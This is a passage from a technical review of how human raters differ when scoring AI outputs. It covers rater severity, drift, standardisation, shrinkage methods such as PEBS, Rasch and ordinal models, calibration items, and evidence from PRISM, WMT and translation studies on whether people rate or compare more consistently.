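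Drift is a change in how a rater scores over time, while anchoring is the influence of the answers they rated just before. A mediocre answer may score higher after a terrible one (contrast) or lower (assimilation). Randomising the order of answers for each rater keeps anchoring from consistently favouring any one answer, but doesn't prevent fatigue. Wolfe, Moulder and Myford (2001), in *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*, found that their method had a better than even chance of detecting practice and fatigue effects only when they were very large.

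### Ceilings and uneven steps

A straight line has no upper limit, so it misrepresents a rater whose scores hit the top of the scale. Fitting one by least squares to the lenient rater's four scores gives a slope of 0.37 and a predicted score of 5.2 for the best answer, which is above the scale's maximum. The slope is low only because the scale caps the rater's scores, but it makes the rater seem to use a narrow range of the scale.

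A line also makes every step on the scale the same size. Eckes and Jin use a model that replaces the line with thresholds between neighbouring categories. For a single criterion it is

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{score}=k)}{P(\text{score}=k-1)} = q_i - \alpha_j - \omega_j\tau_k,$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the rater's severity and $\tau_k$ is the threshold between categories $k-1$ and $k$. The thresholds need not be evenly spaced. The weight $\omega_j$ represents central tendency, because a weight above 1 pushes the thresholds apart and leaves more room for the middle categories.

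Suppose there are three categories with thresholds at −1 and 1, and a rater with zero severity scores an answer of quality 2. The chance of the top score is 81% if the weight is 0.5, 72% if it is 1 and 50% if it is 2. Another version of the model gives each rater their own thresholds, so the step from 3 to 4 can be wide for one person and narrow for another.

### How large the differences are in PRISM

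*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) is probably the best public evidence on how people score AI answers. It contains 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models, often about values or controversial subjects. Participants first used a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" to rate up to four models' answers to their prompt. They then continued with the model they had rated highest, rating two of its answers at each turn. This produced 68,371 ratings, each linked to its rater.

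The software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that participants would not anchor on earlier scores. They could still compare the answers on the screen, so the scores are not purely judgements of single outputs. The interface also affected the scores, which bunch at the slider's two ends (1 and 100) and its starting position (50). After the opening turn, scores are higher and closer together, as we should expect when both answers come from a model the participant likes. A narrow range of scores therefore doesn't establish that a rater tends to use only a narrow part of the scale.

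Some participants rated the same answer to the same prompt. In 40 such cases, the highest and lowest scores were 35 points apart on average. Eight people gave the greeting "Hello! How can I assist you today?" scores ranging from 21 to 100. In 44 cases, one person rated two or more identical answers, and the average difference was only 6 points, with a median of 1.

This suggests that most of the disagreement is between people. But the comparison exaggerates how consistent each person is, because people usually saw the identical answers side by side, as responses to the same prompt. Many of the cases are also greetings, which people may have no firm opinion about.

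*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) fitted the offset-and-slope model to 1,394 PRISM raters, using a reward model's predictions in place of true quality. With one line for all raters, the typical error in predicted scores was 25.5 points. A separate line for each rater, pulled partway towards the average to allow for limited data, reduced the error to 23.3 points, or by 8.6%. Separate offsets alone reduced it by about 7.5%, and separate slopes alone by only 0.7%. In these data, raters seem to differ much more in how high they score overall than in how widely they spread their scores.

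The remaining error is large. Some of it is noise, but some must come from the reward model, which picked the preferred answer only 64% of the time for people it had not trained on. The model learned from everyone's preferences pooled together, so a low slope could mean that a rater uses a narrow part of the scale, or that they want different things from most other people.

Demographics barely predicted who would be lenient. Of the six characteristics that Raj tested, including age, region and politics, only gender had a statistically clear relationship with the offset, and it explained 1.8% of the variation. The straight-line model also did badly outside continuous scales. On MultiPref, a dataset of ordered categories, Raj's formula predicted an 18% reduction in error, but the actual reduction was 0.5%.

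### Three reviewers of one AI agent

Severity can also depend on the question. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied reviews of Zara, an AI agent that conducts video job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Three reviewers scored 2,611 recordings on nine groups of criteria, such as latency and conversation structure, in 14 batches from March to August 2026.

Differences between batches explained 1.4% of the variance in the recordings' overall scores, and adding the reviewers' identities raised this to 16.2%. The 1.4% reflects only changes in the average interview between batches, so these figures don't show that reviewers mattered ten times as much as interview quality. Real differences between interviews in the same batch could account for much of the remaining 84%.

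The reviewer effect comes mostly from two people. Reviewer A scored part of every batch. Reviewer B joined in May and scored recordings from the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower. The gap was 1.40 standard deviations for latency but 0.13 for conversation structure, and the two largely agreed on whether the video had frozen. Zhang and Esposito suggest that a reviewer's severity affects scores most when the question is one of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and little when the reviewer just records an event.

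Reviewer B was also more lenient about critical failures, flagging them in 2.0% of recordings, compared with 5.0% for reviewer A. One offset per person cannot represent this, so the model needs an offset for every combination of rater and criterion. The same seems to be true of AI judges, whose severity varied by item in *Rating the Raters* (2026).

Reviewer B's arrival hid an improvement in the agent. The raw scores rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month, but the trend was 0.102 a month after Zhang and Esposito adjusted for who was reviewing. Reviewer A's scores alone gave a similar trend of 0.124. The analysis assumes that neither reviewer systematically received harder interviews. It also couldn't distinguish a change in the agent from a drift in scoring shared by both reviewers.

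### A rater who scores refusals low

A consistent difference between raters may reflect a difference in values, though rater effects are usually treated as errors. Ratings of refusals are hard to classify as one or the other. In PRISM, answers with typical refusal phrases scored about 9 points lower than other answers of similar length and format. Kirk and colleagues did not control for the prompt or the rater, so this is a rough average. When at least one of the answers was a refusal, people chose a non-refusing model 73% of the time. This is weak evidence that people dislike refusals, since choosing at random among four answers, one of them a refusal, would give 75%.

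Suppose most people score a model's ordinary answers at 60 and its refusals at 45, while one rater scores them at 60 and 20. The offset-and-slope model can fit these scores perfectly with a slope of 2.67, which would imply that the rater has a wide scale spread. To test this, a developer could add answers that most people score at 45 for some other reason, such as a factual mistake. The rater would score these at 20 as well if they have a wide scale spread, but at about 45 if they object specifically to refusals.

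If the low scores are specific to refusals, they could still have several causes. The rater may react to a stock apology without reading further, may not realise that a request was dangerous, or may think "helpful" means doing whatever the user asked. Or the rater may understand all this and believe that an AI system should not withhold information from adults.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, propose testing whether a judgement stays the same when the rater sees the item again later or with equivalent wording. Rewording is useful because, if the penalty disappears when the stock phrases are removed from the refusal, the rater was probably reacting to the phrases. Repetition is less useful because, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge, a rater who has misunderstood "helpful" will misunderstand it the same way the second time. Raj's analysis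 has a similar weakness. Raj attributes the differences in slope mainly to values because they are much larger than noise would produce, but a stable habit of using the scale would also produce large differences.

The more informative tests change what the rater knows. A developer could explain why a request was dangerous, or define "helpful" more precisely, and then ask for the score again. A rater who raises the score had probably misunderstood something. One who keeps it low and gives a reason is more likely to have different values, especially if they also penalise refusals in direct comparisons and distinguish between dangerous and harmless requests.

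Participants' stated views can support this interpretation. For example, some PRISM participants wrote that they wanted an AI system free of censorship, and low scores for refusals would be consistent with that view. But what participants said they valued was only weakly related to their judgements in conversation, so a mismatch between the two isn't good evidence of error.

Another approach is to train a model on one person's ratings and test whether that person likes it. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 participants after two years to try several models without knowing which was which. Participants preferred a model trained on everyone's PRISM ratings to the original model, but adapting it to their own ratings added little. This is some evidence against large, stable differences in values, though the study concerns one small model and general preferences, not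 refusals.

These cases need different remedies. Adjusting the scores corrects for a rater who is merely severe, but if the rater has misread the criterion, the instructions need to change. If a rater scores every model low because all of them serve that person's community badly, the same adjustment removes that complaint from the data. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the PRISM data are not enough to distinguish this last case from ordinary severity. Adjusting the scores did not change their ranking of the 21 models, but ranking models is a much coarser use of the data than training a reward model on individual answers.

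Discarding raters is risky too. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. This shows that the choice of raters matters, but not that removing them made the verdicts more accurate.

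## Correcting for rater differences

If a developer knows who gave each score, they can estimate how each person uses the scale and try to correct for it. The simplest correction assumes that every rater received equally good answers. Later corrections make weaker assumptions but need more data or more careful assignment of answers to raters.

### Standardising each rater's scores

Standardisation subtracts a rater's average score and divides by the standard deviation of their scores:

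$$z_{ij} = \frac{s_{ij}-\bar s_j}{\mathrm{sd}_j}.$$

The result, a z-score, is the number of standard deviations answer $i$ scored above rater $j$'s average. Every rater's z-scores have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so differences in offset and slope disappear. If the strict and lenient raters from the earlier example both score all four answers, their z-scores are as follows.

| Answer | True quality | Strict rater | Lenient rater |
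|---|---|---|---|
| P, better answer | 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| P, worse answer | 2 | −1.39 | −1.50 |
| Q, better answer | 5 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Q, worse answer | 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Standardisation corrects the worst case in the raw data, where the strict rater gave P's better answer a 3 and the lenient rater gave the worse one a 4. The z-scores are 0.20 and −1.50 respectively, so the better answer now ranks higher. But the lenient rater's three 5s are still tied, because standardisation can't recover differences lost at the top of the scale.

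The correction works here because both raters scored the same answers. Suppose instead that two equally strict raters divide the work, so that one gives P's answers a 3 and a 1 and the other gives Q's answers a 4 and a 3. The raw scores correctly show that Q's answers are better on average. Standardisation turns both pairs into +0.71 and −0.71, which hides Q's advantage and makes the two gaps look equal. P's better answer and Q's worse answer both have a quality of 4, but their standardised scores differ by 1.41.

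Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, found signs of this problem at WMT, an annual machine translation conference that ranks systems by their average z-scores. Knowles removed the top system's scores from past rankings and recalculated the rest. If standardisation corrected only for differences between raters, the remaining systems should have stayed in the same order. The order changed in 17 of the 25 rankings based on sentences scored within whole documents, but in none of the 21 based on sentences scored in isolation. With isolated sentences, almost every batch contained output from every system. Whole documents took up too much of a batch for that, so some annotators saw a better mix of systems than others. Many of the changes were small, such as two systems with similar scores swapping places.

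### Fitting offsets through shared answers

A better method estimates the quality of the answers and the severity of the raters together. MacKay, Kenna and colleagues (2015), in *Calibration with confidence*, start from a model that the statistician R. A. Fisher developed for crop trials:

$$s_{ij} = q_i + a_j + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

This is the straight-line model with every slope set to 1. The fitted qualities $q_i$ and offsets $a_j$ minimise the sum of squared errors, with the zero point fixed by a convention such as making the offsets average zero.

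The raters need answers in common for this to work. If the strict and lenient raters both score P's worse answer, they give it a 1 and a 4, so the lenient rater scores 3 points higher. Subtracting 3 from the lenient rater's scores makes them comparable with the strict rater's. The correction also depends on which answers they share. If they share only Q's better answer, which they score 4 and 5, the difference appears to be 1 point because the scale stops at 5. Subtracting 1 from the lenient rater's 4 for P's worse answer gives 3, the same as the strict rater's score for P's better answer.

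We can compare two raters who never scored the same answer if other raters link them. If Ann and Ben both score one answer, and Ben and Cat both score another, the differences between Ann and Ben and between Ben and Cat add up to the difference between Ann and Cat. MacKay and colleagues prove that the model has a unique solution exactly when chains like this connect all the raters. If two groups of raters have no link, we can add a point to the quality of every answer one group scored, subtract a point from that group's offsets, and fit the data equally well. Long chains give less precise estimates, because each link adds the noise of two more scores.

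In a simulation by MacKay and colleagues, 15 assessors scored 3,000 items on a 100-point scale, and the assessors' offsets varied as much as the items' true values. With two assessors per item, plain averages were wrong by about 10 points. Reducing the error to 6 points took more than six assessors per item with plain averages, but only two or three with fitted offsets. Weighting each score by the assessor's stated confidence reduced the error by about one more point. The simulation probably overstates these gains, because it generated scores from the same model that the method fits.

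Adding a slope $b_j$ for each rater also corrects for scale spread. The corrected score is $(s_{ij}-a_j)/b_j$, so a slope of 0.5 doubles the rater's noise along with the differences between their scores. A slope is also harder to estimate than an offset, particularly when each person rates only a few items. John Langford, a programme chair of the 2012 machine learning conference ICML, wrote that the organisers had tried normalising reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful".

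### Partial pooling and PEBS

Partial pooling is a compromise between using one line for everyone and fitting each rater separately. For the offset, it takes a weighted average of the two estimates:

$$\tilde a_j = \lambda_j\,\hat a_j + (1-\lambda_j)\,\bar a, \qquad \lambda_j = \frac{B}{B+V_j}.$$

Here $\hat a_j$ is the offset estimated from rater $j$'s own scores, $\bar a$ is the average offset across raters, $B$ is the variance of the true offsets between raters, and $V_j$ is the variance of the error in $\hat a_j$. The shrinkage weight $\lambda_j$ is near 1 for a rater with many scores and near 0 for one with very few. The method assumes that raters resemble draws from one population, so the average offset is a reasonable guess for a rater with few scores.

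PEBS, which stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, is the method behind Raj's analysis of the PRISM ratings. It has four steps.

1. Train one reward model on everyone's preferences, and leave it unchanged from then on.
2. For each rater, use least squares to fit a line that predicts their scores from the reward model's scores.
3. Estimate how much the true slopes vary by taking the variance of the fitted slopes and subtracting the part that sampling error would produce. Do the same for the offsets.
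4. Compute the shrinkage weights, and pull each rater's slope and offset towards the average.

Raj estimates that in PRISM the variance of the offsets is about 116 and the variance of the noise in a single score is about 552, so $V_j$ is roughly 552 divided by the rater's number of scores. A rater with 6 scores has a weight of 0.56, so if those scores put the rater's offset 20 points above the average, PEBS puts it 11 points above. With 50 scores, the weight is 0.91 and PEBS puts the offset 18 points above.

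Most of the improvement on PRISM came from fitting a separate line for each rater. Without shrinkage, separate lines cut the typical error from 25.52 points to 23.73, and shrinkage lowered it to 23.33. Shrinkage matters more when data are scarce. Separate lines without it needed about 20 scores per rater to match the global line, while PEBS beat the global line with 5 or more but did worse with around 3. PEBS also made predictions worse for 28% of raters. Raj warns that PEBS pulls people with few ratings hardest towards the average, which is a concern if they come mostly from underrepresented groups. The overall reduction in error fell from 8.6% to 5.9% when Raj tested each line on conversations not used to fit it.

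PEBS can't improve predictions of which answer a given rater prefers, because a line with a positive slope never changes the order of two answers. Accuracy on pairs was 68.34% with or without shrinkage. Only measures that depend on the size of the scores can improve. One of these, the Bradley–Terry loss, fell by 5.7% on average, but the median change was close to zero. Raj attributes the gain to a minority of raters with unusual offsets. But an offset cancels out of the difference between two scores from the same rater, so the slopes seem a likelier source.

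Raj also tested what PEBS learns from the reward model by shuffling the model's scores, so that they contained no information about the answers. The offsets still improved the results, but the slopes helped only with the real scores. The offsets don't depend on the real scores because we can learn that someone usually gives scores around 80 without knowing anything about the answers they rated. Offsets alone account for most of the improvement on PRISM, so PEBS mainly learns each person's average score there.

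The method did not always transfer to other models. The HelpSteer2 data do not identify individual raters, so Raj treated its five attributes, such as coherence and verbosity, as if they were five raters. With reward models trained to predict coherence, PEBS reduced the error on coherence by 42% for one built on Phi-3, but increased it by 171% for one built on Llama-3-8B and by 110% for one built on Yi-1.5-34B. The Llama and Yi models gave nearly the same prediction for every answer, which leaves little basis for fitting a line, though Raj doesn't claim to have established the cause. This test is rather artificial. With real raters, on PRISM and on a dataset of harm ratings, PEBS reduced the error for all three reward models Raj tried, one of them from the Llama family. The failure of PEBS on MultiPref's ordered categories is more relevant to Likert ratings.

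### Ordinal models with rater terms

Ordinal models drop the assumption that the steps on the scale are equal. The many-facet Rasch model extends the threshold model from the previous section to several criteria:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{score}=k)}{P(\text{score}=k-1)} = q_i - \delta_c - \alpha_j - \tau_k.$$

The new term $\delta_c$ is the difficulty of criterion $c$, which is high if even good answers rarely score well on it. As before, $\alpha_j$ is the rater's severity and $\tau_k$ is the threshold between neighbouring categories.

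With one criterion and only two categories, the formula reduces to the original Rasch model. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) gives its usual form, in which the probability of a correct answer to a test question is a logistic function of ability minus difficulty. For binary approvals, quality replaces ability and severity replaces difficulty:

$$P(\text{approve}) = \sigma(q_i-\alpha_j).$$

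A strict rater with a severity of 4.5 would approve an answer of quality 4 with a probability of 38%, while a lenient rater with a severity of 1.5 would approve it with a probability of 92%. A thumbs-down from the lenient rater is therefore much stronger evidence against an answer. If a rater approves everything, the best-fitting severity is infinitely low, and the approvals then provide no information about quality. Partial pooling can keep the severity estimate finite.

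Cumulative link models instead ask how likely a score is to reach category $k$ or higher. With a logistic link and rater terms, the formula is

$$P(s_{ij}\ge k) = \sigma\big(b_j(q_i-\alpha_j-\tau_k)\big).$$

The basic version sets $b_j$ to 1 for every rater. The graded response model lets it vary between raters, so some raters' scores respond more sharply to quality than others'.

All these models handle the top of the scale better than a straight-line model does. A straight-line model treats the lenient rater's two 5s for prompt Q as evidence that the answers are equally good. An ordinal model treats each 5 only as a sign that the quality probably lies above the last threshold, so the strict rater's 4 and 3 can determine which answer is better.

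Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, used a many-facet Rasch model to correct OpenAI's public ratings of news summaries. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries from 19 sources, most of them language models, on four seven-point scales. A model trained only to imitate example summaries had the highest raw average of any model. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked above it and above the human-written summaries. Severe raters, including one who favoured the middle of the scale, had scored one of these two models.

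This is a reason to check for rater effects, but the new ranking is uncertain. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the study a proof of concept. They fitted the model to each source of summaries separately because a joint version had no unique solution. Each fit has its own zero point unless the fits are linked, so comparing average quality between sources is risky.

The standard model treats all raters as equally consistent, as *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) explains. Generalised versions relax this assumption but still assume that severity and consistency don't depend on the order in which people rate, so they can't account for drift.

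A fitted ordinal model can also show that a rating scale doesn't work. In *Rating the Raters*, nine language models rated social media comments for signs of hate speech, and several questions had thresholds out of order. When this happens, some middle category isn't the most likely response at any level of quality, and merging it with a neighbour often helps. The question about violence had disordered thresholds even though the models agreed well on it, so high agreement doesn't establish that raters are using every category sensibly.

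### When the scales are completely unknown

Every correction so far assumes something about the form of a rater's scale. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, ask what is still possible without such assumptions. In their thought experiment, two reviewers each score one of two items, assigned at random. The reviewers' scales are arbitrary and unknown, except that each reviewer would give a better item a higher score.

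When two reviewers each score a different item, it seems their scores can't help identify the better one. If one reviewer always scores above the other, picking the item with the higher score means picking that reviewer's item, which is better only half the time. Wang and Shah prove that no fixed rule beats guessing in every case.

A randomised rule does. If the scores differ by $d$, it picks the higher-scored item with probability

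$$\frac{1+g(d)}{2},$$

where $g$ rises from 0 towards 1, for example $g(d)=d/(1+d)$. The rule works because the two possible assignments produce different gaps. Measure the gap as the better item's score minus the worse item's score. The gaps under the two assignments add up to

$$[f_1(x)-f_1(y)] + [f_2(x)-f_2(y)],$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the reviewers' scales, $x$ is the better item's quality and $y$ the worse item's. Both brackets are positive, because each reviewer would score the better item higher. If one assignment gives a misleading gap, the other must therefore give a larger gap in the right direction. The rule trusts large gaps more, so on average it gains more than it loses.

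For example, if the strict rater scores the better of P's two answers, it gets a 3 and the worse one gets a 4, a 1-point lead for the worse answer. If the lenient rater scores the better answer, it gets a 5 and the worse one gets a 1, a 4-point lead for the better answer. With $g(d)=d/(1+d)$, the rule picks the better answer 25% of the time in the first case and 90% in the second. The average is 57.5%, compared with 50% for always trusting the higher score.

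The theorem shows that scores from uncalibrated raters can contain information beyond their order, contrary to a common belief. But the advantage over guessing, though always positive, can be arbitrarily small. In a simulation where one reviewer scored 1 point too high on items with qualities between 0 and 1, the rule was right about 55% of the time. When both reviewers were accurate, it was right a little over 60% of the time, although picking the higher score would always have been right. The result also requires random assignment and careful raters whose scores match their own rankings. Wang and Shah, who had peer review in mind, caution that quick crowdsourced tasks may not meet the second condition. A developer with many scores per rater would do much better to estimate each rater's scale.

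### Reducing the problem before collection

One way to limit rater effects is to give the same person all the answers to a prompt. The rater's severity then cancels out of the differences between the scores. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues tested this in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), using nearly 140,000 judgements by professional translators. They repeatedly simulated studies from the data and checked whether pairs of studies ranked the translation systems consistently. For English to German, giving one rater every system's translation of a document roughly doubled the chance of a consistent ranking, compared with unrestricted assignment. Standardisation helped most when the assignment was poor, and usually added only a little when it was good.

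On a fixed budget, Riley and colleagues also got more consistent rankings by rating each translation once than by rating half as many twice. This is good advice for ranking translation systems but incomplete for reward data. If only one person rates the responses to a prompt, that person's severity doesn't affect the gaps between the scores, but it is still included in the prompt offset. Measuring offsets requires some overlap between raters.

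Calibration items provide overlap with little extra work, since every rater scores the same small set in addition to their other items. *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (2022) used 1,000 such items to compare teams working on different languages. Each item paired a machine translation into English with an English reference translation, so all the teams could judge it. The paper corrected each team's results by adding the consensus score on these items minus the team's average on them. If the consensus were 3.5 and a team averaged 3.1, the team's results would rise by 0.4. This correction assumes that people are equally strict when comparing two English sentences and when comparing English with another language.

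WMT collected calibration sets of up to 100 sentences for six language pairs in 2022. Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, found large differences between annotators who had scored the same sentences. On a scale from 0 to 100, one annotator never went below 52, and another used only the five values from 83 to 87. Some annotators gave mostly extreme scores, a pattern that standardisation preserves. Calibration takes up a smaller share of the work when annotators score more sentences overall. The median annotator scored 800 further sentences for English to Japanese and 3,600 for English to Chinese, so the calibration set was about 11% of the work for Japanese and 3% for Chinese. Knowles warns that people may also behave differently on calibration items if these are much better or worse than the other items they score.

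Developers can also anchor the scale by describing what particular scores mean. WMT's 2022 slider had seven tick marks, four of them with descriptions such as "Most meaning preserved and few grammar mistakes", and some annotators placed nearly all their scores at or near the marks. In earlier years the slider had five marks, and the scores of such annotators clustered around those instead. This shows that anchors affect where scores fall, but not that they make a 4 mean the same thing to everyone. OpenAI's instructions for rating summaries described scores of 1, 4 and 7, and agreement between its raters was still only poor to moderate. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish report weighted kappas of 0.31 to 0.50, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. These figures are low partly because most scores were near the top of the scale. Without a comparison group that had no descriptions,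 we can't tell whether the anchors helped.

The evidence on training is also indirect. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish cite research that found few large rater effects among the experienced, carefully trained raters who mark educational tests. But the professional translators in the study by Riley and colleagues still differed in harshness, apparently because some classed errors as major that others considered minor. Training probably reduces rater effects without removing them, so it is worth recording who gave each score even when the raters are experts.

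## Whether people rate or compare more consistently

People are often said to compare answers more consistently than they rate them. One reason is that a person's severity cancels out when they compare two answers. Christiano's team reported the difference from experience, and Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, complain that researchers often repeat the claim without checking it. Studies that collected both kinds of judgement mostly find comparisons more consistent, but in translation the advantage is close to zero.

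### Measuring reliability

Intra-rater reliability is how well one person's judgements agree when repeated, and inter-rater reliability is how well different people's judgements agree. Both differ from validity, which is whether a judgement measures what it is supposed to measure. Someone who always gives the longest answer the highest score is reliable, but the scores measure length rather than quality.

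The percentage of matching judgements is a poor measure of reliability because some matches happen by chance. Two people who each approve 90% of answers at random will agree 82% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

Here $D_o$ is the average disagreement between judgements of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between any two judgements in the data. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and negative for agreement below that. Disagreement between two approval judgements is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't, and disagreement between two scores on an interval scale is their squared difference.

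The strict rater in the earlier example scored the four answers 3, 1, 4 and 3, and the lenient rater scored them 5, 4, 5 and 5. These scores give $D_o = 4.5$ and $D_e = 3.86$, so alpha is −0.17, although the two raters never order any pair of answers in opposite ways. Standardising each rater's scores raises alpha to 0.94.

Alpha also depends on how much the judgements vary. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI responses were in form and in meaning, using a five-point scale. Two annotators' ratings were within a point of each other about equally often for form (84%) and meaning (82%), but alpha was 0.61 for form and 0.33 for meaning. This is probably because the ratings for meaning varied less, which raises chance agreement. A difference in alpha between two tasks is therefore weak evidence that people are better at one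 of them.

### A test on translations

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler collected both ratings and comparisons of 800 German-to-English translations for *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They grouped the translations into 400 pairs that were similar in length but different in quality. Sixteen university students rated single translations from 1 to 5, while 14 chose the better translation in each pair or declared no preference. The researchers repeated 100 of the pairs in the comparison task, and the 200 translations from those pairs in the rating task, to measure intra-rater reliability.

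| Judgements | Inter-rater alpha | Average intra-rater alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 0.231 | 0.401 |
| Ratings, standardised | 0.282 | 0.401 |
| Comparisons | 0.239 | 0.509 |
| Standardised ratings, 8 most self-consistent raters | 0.506 | 0.553 |
| Comparisons, 5 most self-consistent raters | 0.391 | 0.726 |
| Standardised ratings, without the most disputed translations | 0.324 | 0.385 |
| Comparisons, without the most disputed pairs | 0.352 | 0.572 |

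Before any filtering, people agreed with each other about equally well in both tasks. Individuals seemed more consistent with themselves when comparing than when rating, but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). Small differences between the alphas for the two tasks also mean little, because the researchers used an interval-scale alpha for ratings and an ordinal one for comparisons.

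Removing people who contradicted themselves helped the ratings more than the comparisons, because more of the people rating had done so, while removing disputed items helped the comparisons more. Students who compared translations said it was hard to choose between two that were similar or similarly bad, while those who rated them struggled to weigh different types of error. The students scored comparing 5.7 on average and rating 4.8, on a scale from 1 (very difficult) to 10 (very easy).

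The 2020 paper cites the filtered alphas of 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for comparisons as proof that, for translation, the common claim that people compare more consistently than they rate is false. That seems too strong. The ratings figure comes from half of the people who rated, and the comparisons figure from about a third of those who compared, with a different cut-off for each group. In the unfiltered data, neither method is clearly more consistent.

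The ratings did produce better training results. Kreutzer and colleagues trained a regression reward model on the standardised ratings and a Bradley–Terry model on the comparisons. They correlated each model's rewards with the amount of editing that 1,314 new translations needed to match a human reference. The correlation, which should be strongly negative for a good reward model, was −0.22 for the model trained on ratings and −0.13 for the one trained on comparisons. Training a translation system on these rewards raised its BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 27.0 to 28.1 with the ratings model and to 27.8 with the comparisons model.

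The researchers attribute this advantage partly to reliability, but ratings kept about the same advantage in their simulation, where an automatic quality score replaced the human judges. The correlations were −0.26 for ratings and −0.13 for comparisons, and the BLEU scores were 28.2 and 27.8. Since the simulation involved no human inconsistency, the advantage probably came from the extra information in scores or from the way the two models learned.

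### When the same people do both

When one group of people rates and another compares, differences between the groups can hide or exaggerate a difference between the tasks. Two later studies avoided this by having the same people do both.

Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had the same three professional translators judge each translation in every format. In one format, the translators marked the errors in a single translation, and the researchers calculated a score from their number and severity. In another, the translators saw two translations and said which was better and by how much.

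Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 experts to judge Chinese paintings on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. Each expert rated 50 paintings from 1 to 5 and, after a two-day break, compared 612 pairs of them.

Both papers converted the scores into choices, treating equal scores as a tie, and calculated alpha on the same pairs.

| Task | Choices derived from scores | Direct choices |
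|---|---|---|
| Translation, Chinese to English | 0.218 | 0.238 |
| Translation, English to German | 0.235 | 0.240 |
| Chinese paintings | 0.309 | 0.373 |

The advantage of comparing is tiny for translation and modest for paintings. Differences in the experts' severity can't explain the gap for paintings, even though their average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, because the conversion only compares ratings from the same expert. Ties, which are common on a five-point scale, may explain part of the gap. The experts also always rated the paintings before comparing them, so familiarity may have made their comparisons more consistent.

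Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage remained when they used equal numbers of ratings and comparisons. But the full set of comparisons took about 108 hours of expert time and the ratings about 7, so a developer on a fixed budget could collect far more ratings of each painting.

Song and colleagues also tried a third format, in which translators marked errors while seeing both translations together. This gave the highest agreement, with alphas of 0.251 for Chinese to English and 0.359 for English to German. For Chinese to English, when the same error appeared in two translations, translators marked it in each of them 68% of the time, compared with 27% when they saw one translation at a time. Seeing the translations together seems to have helped more than replacing the scores with a choice.

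### Best–worst scaling

Best–worst scaling is a form of comparison in which people see several items, usually four, and pick the best and the worst. If someone picks A as the best and D as the worst, we know that A beats B, C and D, and that B and C beat D. These two choices give us the order of five of the six possible pairs, all except B against C. An item's score is the percentage of times people picked it as best minus the percentage of times they picked it as worst.

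*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) tested whether people rate or compare more consistently, using 3,207 English words and short phrases. Crowdworkers judged how positive or negative each term was, using either best–worst choices or a nine-point scale. Kiritchenko and Mohammad randomly split each method's annotations in half, scored every term from each half, and correlated the two sets of scores.

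With all the data, this split-half reliability was 0.98 for best–worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best–worst scaling needed about 30% as many annotations as ratings did to reach 0.95. The gap in reliability was much larger for complex phrases. For positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", reliability was 0.79 for best–worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings, though there were only 83 such phrases.

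This is good evidence that best–worst scaling ranks short phrases more reliably than ratings do for a given number of annotations. But each best–worst annotation involves two choices among four terms, while each rating involves one term. Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not compare the effort involved, so it is unclear how much of the advantage would remain if workers spent the same time on each method. Four long AI answers would also take much more reading than four phrases.

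### Repeating the same judgement

Asking people to judge the same item twice shows how far their feedback reflects a settled opinion. Kiritchenko and Mohammad had workers rate 180 of the terms twice, from a few minutes to a few days apart. Workers changed their rating 37% of the time, by an average of 1.27 points when they did, and changes were more common after longer gaps.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest testing consistency by repeating or rewording an item, changing the order of presentation, and asking about the same value through different items. They found large inconsistencies when people rated repeated or reworded items. One PRISM participant gave the same exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100, they identified three pairs of prompts that meant the same thing. In 17% of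 281 cases, a person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

The researchers also examined 44 cases in which a PRISM participant gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, meaning answers from people who have no real opinion, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. We can't estimate how common non-attitudes are in the full dataset from these proportions, because the sample excludes more consistent ratings.

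Keeping only the most consistent raters, as Kreutzer and colleagues did in their filtered data, can change the overall judgments as well as reduce noise. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average.

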